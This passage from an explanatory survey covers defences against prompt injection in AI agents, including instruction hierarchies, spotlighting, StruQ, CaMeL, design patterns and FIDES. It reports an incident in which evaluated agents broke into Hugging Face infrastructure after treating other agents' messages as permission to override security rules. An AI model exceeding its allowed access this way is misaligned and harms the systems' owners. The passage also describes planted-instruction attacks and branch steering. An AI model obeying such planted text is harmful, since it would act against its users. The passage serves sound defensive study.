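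Anthropic takes nearly the same position in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Claude acts for three kinds of "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. It generally trusts them in that order, but the hierarchy is not strict, since operators cannot take away certain protections from users. Documents, search results and tool results are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information, not as commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take that into account and decide what to do based on what its principals want.

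Anthropic also asks Claude to judge whether to believe an input, separately from whether to obey it. Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool but should be sceptical of a low-quality website. Ranking the sources of instructions would not help with a false opening time in the bicycle shop's reviews, because it would contain no instruction.

When Claude directs other copies of itself, the directing copy counts as an operator or user for the others. Their replies are conversational inputs, so they cannot give it orders. An incident at OpenAI shows the risk of agents treating each other's messages as authoritative. During an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for information that might help with their tasks. According to Chen and colleagues, some agents had taken messages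 from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages, and no outsider had planted those messages.

Conflicting instructions can also come from the same source. In a program, a second assignment to a variable replaces the first, whatever the programmer intended. Under OpenAI's rule, a later instruction usually overrides an earlier one of equal authority, but the model has to work out whether it was meant to. Mowshowitz discusses a user who tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a lava cake, the model should check before ordering it, but if they ask for it "even though I told you not to", the model should order it.

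These documents set out what the companies want, but the models do not always follow them. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, as CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### Marking the data

A model can follow any of these rules only if it can tell where each piece of text came from. The simplest way to mark text is with a delimiter, such as quotation marks or a line reading "CV:", but an attacker can type these too. Spotlighting, a method that Microsoft researchers published in 2024, makes the mark harder to fake. In one version, software replaces every space in the untrusted text with an unusual character, so a CV might read `Bookkeeper^at^a^bakery`, and the prompt includes a note that text marked this way is data. The software adds the marks after the attacker has finished writing, so any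 planted instruction gets them too. Another version encodes the whole text in base64, which works only with models that decode it reliably. Both versions depend on the model obeying the note instead of the planted instruction, which it can still read.

StruQ, also from 2024, combines marks with training. It reserves special tokens to separate instructions from data and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so an attacker cannot forge the boundary. The developers then use examples with instructions planted in the data to train the model to ignore them. SecAlign, a successor with the same first author, Sizhe Chen, gives the model two answers to each example and trains it to prefer the one that follows the real instruction over the one that follows the planted instruction. The goal–goal training uses the same kind of paired answers.

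Wallace and colleagues point out that StruQ teaches a model to ignore every instruction in the data, whereas under their ranking the model follows a user's compatible instructions. StruQ therefore suits a program that only summarizes or translates, and the ranking suits an assistant that takes requests.

Other designs put the mark inside the network, as ASIDE does by rotating data tokens. One adds a learned list of numbers to each token's representation according to the token's role. The model receives the mark with every token, so it doesn't have to keep track of a boundary many pages back. But the ASIDE results showed that a model can carry a perfectly readable mark and still obey a planted instruction.

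Zverev and colleagues' separation test measures this directly. The unrelated instruction that they place among the instructions or in the data is a question with an easily recognized answer, and the score is:

separation = (questions answered only when among the instructions) / (questions answered when among the instructions)

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions when they are in the instructions, and 20 of those 80 when they are in the data. It leaves the other 60 unanswered in the data, so its score is 60/80, or 75%. Dividing by 80 instead of 100 keeps the model's general ability to answer questions from affecting its score.

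The score is based on harmless questions that contain no attempts to persuade the model, so a high score is necessary for security but far from sufficient. Newer tests mostly measure which source a model obeys when instructions conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) adds that an older test, IHEval, used prewritten tool calls, so it could not show how an agent would act when choosing its own actions.

### Attackers who adapt

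In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reported that published defences did much worse against attackers who adapted to them than in their original tests. A fixed test uses attacks written earlier, often against a different model, while a real attacker can revise an attack after seeing it fail.

In an OpenAI study, Guo and colleagues hired 127 people to attack GPT-5 Mini, a version of it trained on IH-Challenge, and the trained version with a monitor. The monitor was a second copy of the model that checked each reply for violations. Attackers could refine their messages as often as they liked, and those who succeeded against a given target shared a bounty, usually $510.

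| Target | Average attempts per task | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks on which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% |
| Trained version | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| Trained version with monitor | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

The training helped a lot, but people still beat the trained version on more than a tenth of tasks, even though it scored 100% on OpenAI's fixed prompt injection test. It had trained on these kinds of task, so it might do worse on unfamiliar ones.

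When the team trained a model to attack the same fixed target, its success rate started low and rose throughout training. The monitor slowed this rise considerably. It has a drawback, though, because in the team's other tests, adding safeguards to the already trained model gave little extra resistance and led to a greater loss of ability.

A failure rate of 0.4% would be excellent for a model that multiplies numbers, but it would give an attacker making independent attempts an even chance of success after about 170 of them. Software can send 170 emails in seconds. Repeated attempts don't help against a parameterized query, because each one fails for the same reason.

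Attackers also search for inputs that a model usually gets wrong, rather than sampling at random. The average success rate over many attacks is a poor guide to the success rate of the best one, which an attacker can reuse once they have found it.

### When the data contains useful instructions

A developer could lower the failure rate by making the model stricter, but the model might then refuse more harmless requests. Guo and colleagues tested this by leaving the harmless tasks that look forbidden out of training. The model's average resistance rose only slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%. Its score on tests of unnecessary refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on sensitive requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

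Even perfect ranking would leave a problem, because people often want a model to follow instructions in a document. A user might ask an agent to install a program by following its README, or to make the changes a colleague listed in an email. The document has no authority of its own, but the user has given it some, and it is unclear how much. Installing three packages is clearly part of the job, unlike uploading the user's passwords. A step that turns off a security setting is harder to judge, because some real programs need it. Ranking cannot settle this, since all the steps come from the same file.

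Some researchers want more levels. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* points out that a coding agent gets guidance from system prompts, skills and tool descriptions, which deserve different amounts of trust, and that a group chat may have administrators, moderators and ordinary members who all count as "the user". It proposes letting developers set the levels for each situation instead of fixing them in training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a model on five fixed levels and penalizes it more heavily for serious violations, such as letting a tool's output override a safety rule, than for minor ones.

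Extra levels help only when someone knows in advance how far to trust each source, and the users who installed malicious skills did not. The agent that asked before running the README's installer left the decision to the user, which is sensible for one command. But an agent that asks about every step saves its user little work, and a user who has approved forty harmless steps may not read the next request.

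## CaMeL: turning the request into a real program before reading untrusted text

Training makes a model less likely to obey a planted instruction, but a determined attacker can keep trying. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, introduced CaMeL, a design that limits what the model reading an untrusted document can affect, on the assumption that the model may do whatever the document's writer wants. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", where capabilities are tags that record where a piece of data came from and who may see it.

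### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in April 2023. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads emails, files or web pages. A quarantined model reads those but has no tools. It stores what it finds under a label such as `$email-summary-1`. The privileged model can then have the software display the stored text without reading it.

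In CaMeL, the privileged model, or planner, writes a complete program in a restricted version of Python. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model, or reader, whenever the program needs a fact from a document. The team chose Python because models already write it well, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

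In the paper's main example, a user wants to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. The planner might write:

```
notes = find_latest_notes()
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
title = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
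```

At this point, neither model has seen the notes. The interpreter then runs the program line by line. It tags `address` and `title` as coming from the notes, which makes them untrusted. Before sending the email, it runs a policy, which is a short Python function that receives the tool call, its arguments and their tags, and either allows or blocks the call, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe in *CaMeLoT*.

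### What hostile text can change

Suppose an outsider has added a line to the notes telling any AI model that reads them to email the payroll file to the outsider and delete the notes.

| Attacker's aim | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete the notes | Fails, because the program contains no deletion and the reader has no tools |
| Send the document to the attacker | The reader may return the attacker's address, but the policy blocks the email or has the user approve it |
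| Send Bob the payroll file | The reader may return the wrong title, and only a policy that checks who may see the file will stop the email |

The two-model pattern alone would have sent the document to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw in Willison's original proposal and added the tags and policies to fix it. The policy also applies when the notes give Bob's real address, so the user has to confirm that address if they have not already approved it.

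Control-flow integrity protects the order of steps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it for agents in terms of a plan, which is a program that determines which tools run, and in what order, for any results the tools might return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it follows a plan made only from the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan can contain an `if`, and untrusted text can influence which branch runs but cannot add a branch.

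CaMeL restores the boundary between code and data by moving control out of the prompt. A parameterized query protects a database in much the same way. The planner acts as a compiler from English to Python, and the interpreter enforces the resulting program. The planner can still misunderstand the request, but not because of anything in the notes.

A planner can also write a program in which untrusted text determines which tools are called. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) turned off CaMeL's policies and ran a test task that involves reading a file and following its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop that read instructions from the file and called the matching tools, which made the program an interpreter for untrusted English. Attacks planted in the file then succeeded.

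### Results on AgentDojo

The usual test for such systems is *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 tasks involving office work, banking, travel and workplace chat. The original version combined these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security tests, and a later version has 949. In a typical test, the user wants a summary of unread emails, and one email contains an instruction to send the user's calendar to an outside server. Ordinary code then checks whether, for example, an email went out or money moved, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

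The latest version of the CaMeL paper reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Results depend heavily on the model. With GPT-4o, CaMeL is reported to have completed 53.6% of tasks, and no attacks succeeded. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, ran GPT-4o without a defence. It completed 83.0% of tasks, but 57.7% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

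Other teams have had worse results with CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, tested an adapted version of CaMeL's code that completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, though it blocked all 629 attacks. Rivals have little reason to tune CaMeL well, but much of the shortfall may come from its policies. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL with GPT-5.2 completed 32 of 48 runs on the banking tasks with policies off and 18 with them on. Some of these tasks involve acting on the contents of a file, which a strict policy forbids.

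CaMeL reduces task success less when the model is a better planner. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on industrial maintenance tasks, using several agents at once. It lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

A score of zero successful attacks on AgentDojo is weak evidence of security. In a multi-agent version of the test, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the attacks in the benchmark. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also recorded zero successful attacks with a simple filter, a model that removes suspicious instructions from tool results, and GPT-4o still completed 74% of tasks. They concluded that the benchmark needs stronger attacks. CaMeL's structure is a better reason to trust it than its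 test score, because no wording in the notes can add a line to its program, whereas an attacker can search for wording that gets past a filter.

### Gaps in the guarantee

The argument also depends on the interpreter tagging every value correctly. Garby and colleagues found cases where it does not. Inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, for example, could make the value count as trusted. A less obvious leak involves a program like this one, where `balance` is secret:

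```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("outsider@example.com", "rich!")
```

If the balance is high, `tmp` becomes false and the interpreter tags it as secret. The program then skips the line that would change `rich`, so `rich` never gets the tag. The email goes out and reveals that the balance is above the threshold. An attacker cannot write this program, because the planner never receives the attacker's text, but the policies are supposed to hold for any program the planner writes.

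CaMeL also lets the planner try again when a program fails, and each failure can reveal a little more about the data. CaMeL censors the error messages, but without a formal guarantee. Garby and colleagues therefore designed a small programming language with computer-checked proofs that labels limit what untrusted data can influence. The planner can make explicit exceptions, called endorsements. Their agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models.

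In both, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment was listed in a file, and the attacker had changed the file. The CaMeL paper treats the same case as outside what its system is meant to prevent. This is reasonable, because a record of where a value came from cannot show whether it is true.

CaMeL also trusts everything in the user's request, as Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. If the user pastes in text from an attacker's web page, the planner reads it as part of the request.

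### Tasks that fit badly

Someone has to write and update the policies. If the policies are too strict, the user has to approve too many actions. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

The planner also has to anticipate what the documents will contain. If the notes say that Carol has a newer version of Bob's document, a normal agent can write to Carol, but the program above can't because it has no instruction to do so. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures on benign tasks came from committing to a plan too early. They also had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planner writes code to process results it has not seen.

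The problem is worse for agents that click on a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write branches for pop-ups, failed clicks and other likely events. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan went unused in a given run. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

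These plans also gave attackers more branches to exploit. In an attack called branch steering, a web advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The plan already has a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the fake button and lands on the attacker's site without departing from the plan. Policies for clicks are hard to write because a click can do almost anything, whereas `send_email` always sends an email.

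The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one CaMeL agent searched a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The user wanted a summary sent to a colleague, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinator's program pasted the summary into its English request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and wrote a program that also emailed the data to the outsider.

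Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request between agents separate fields for instructions and data, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains a tool's output. The average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

### Simpler designs, and the privilege-drop rule

Many applications need less than a full program. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the CaMeL paper, describes six designs. All six require that once a model has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action.

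| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Misdirect the choice, if it is in the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading anything | Change the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Change the answer for its own document |
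| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles the reader's results without seeing them | Change those results |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change values, unless a policy intervenes |
| Context minimization | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the action taken before the removal |

Map-reduce would suit the recruiter whose model scores CVs. A separate model would read each CV and could return only a number. A hidden line in a CV could still raise that candidate's score, but it could not lower anyone else's or send an email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that such designs cannot do every task, and they doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current language models.

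David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, a rule that came from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. CaMeL applies this rule to each model separately. The reader gets the outsider's text and has no tools, while the planner gets only the user's request and keeps the user's privileges. So the assistant can still send email after reading the notes, which the rule would forbid if one model did both jobs. But the reader's answers end up in privileged tool calls, so the policies have to restrict those answers too.

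### Products and follow-up systems

In May 2026, Microsoft added a related system, FIDES, to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. Unlike CaMeL's planner, an agent using FIDES can choose each step after seeing earlier results. Software labels everything the agent reads as trusted or untrusted and records who may see it. Anything the agent writes gets the most restrictive combination of those labels.

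Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, whose agent is answering email. Priya has sent Alex some unpublished sales figures, and Marco, who is not allowed to see them, has written to ask about them. After the agent reads both messages, the people who may see its reply are:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore cannot send the reply to Marco on its own. This prevents a leak even though nobody has attacked the system.

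Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives another example, similar to the attack on Cline, whose issue sorter could run shell commands. A public bug report contains an instruction to post a file of passwords as a comment. The agent may obey and read the file, but the software then labels the session private and blocks the public comment. Developers can also block a tool once the agent has read untrusted text. Blocking Cline's shell this way would have stopped the attack, but it would also have made the shell useless for sorting issues, since strangers write them.

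FIDES treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public, so forgetting a label leaves a security gap. Microsoft and GitHub have also added experimental labels to GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, but they don't yet cover every tool.

Other researchers have tried to reduce CaMeL's cost or detect problems earlier. *CapLite* (2026), a design for small models, completed as many tasks under attack as CaMeL at less than a fifth of the cost, and none of the 13,935 attacks on it succeeded. CaMeLoT checks the planner's program before running it. For example, a company might require approval before software disconnects a computer from its network. CaMeLoT searches every path through a model of the program, and if one skips the approval, it returns that path to the planner, which can repair the program. CaMeL would detect the missing approval only when it reached the disconnection, after running all the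 earlier steps.

Google's Chrome browser uses a smaller part of the idea. Its agent has a User Alignment Critic, a separate model that approves or rejects each proposed action. Parker (2025) says in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that CaMeL partly inspired this design. The critic receives a description of the action but not the web page, so the page cannot give it instructions directly. The main model still reads the page and chooses each action as it goes. This lets the agent respond to unexpected pages, but its protection depends partly on the critic rejecting harmful actions, whereas CaMeL's interpreter cannot run a step that is missing from the program.
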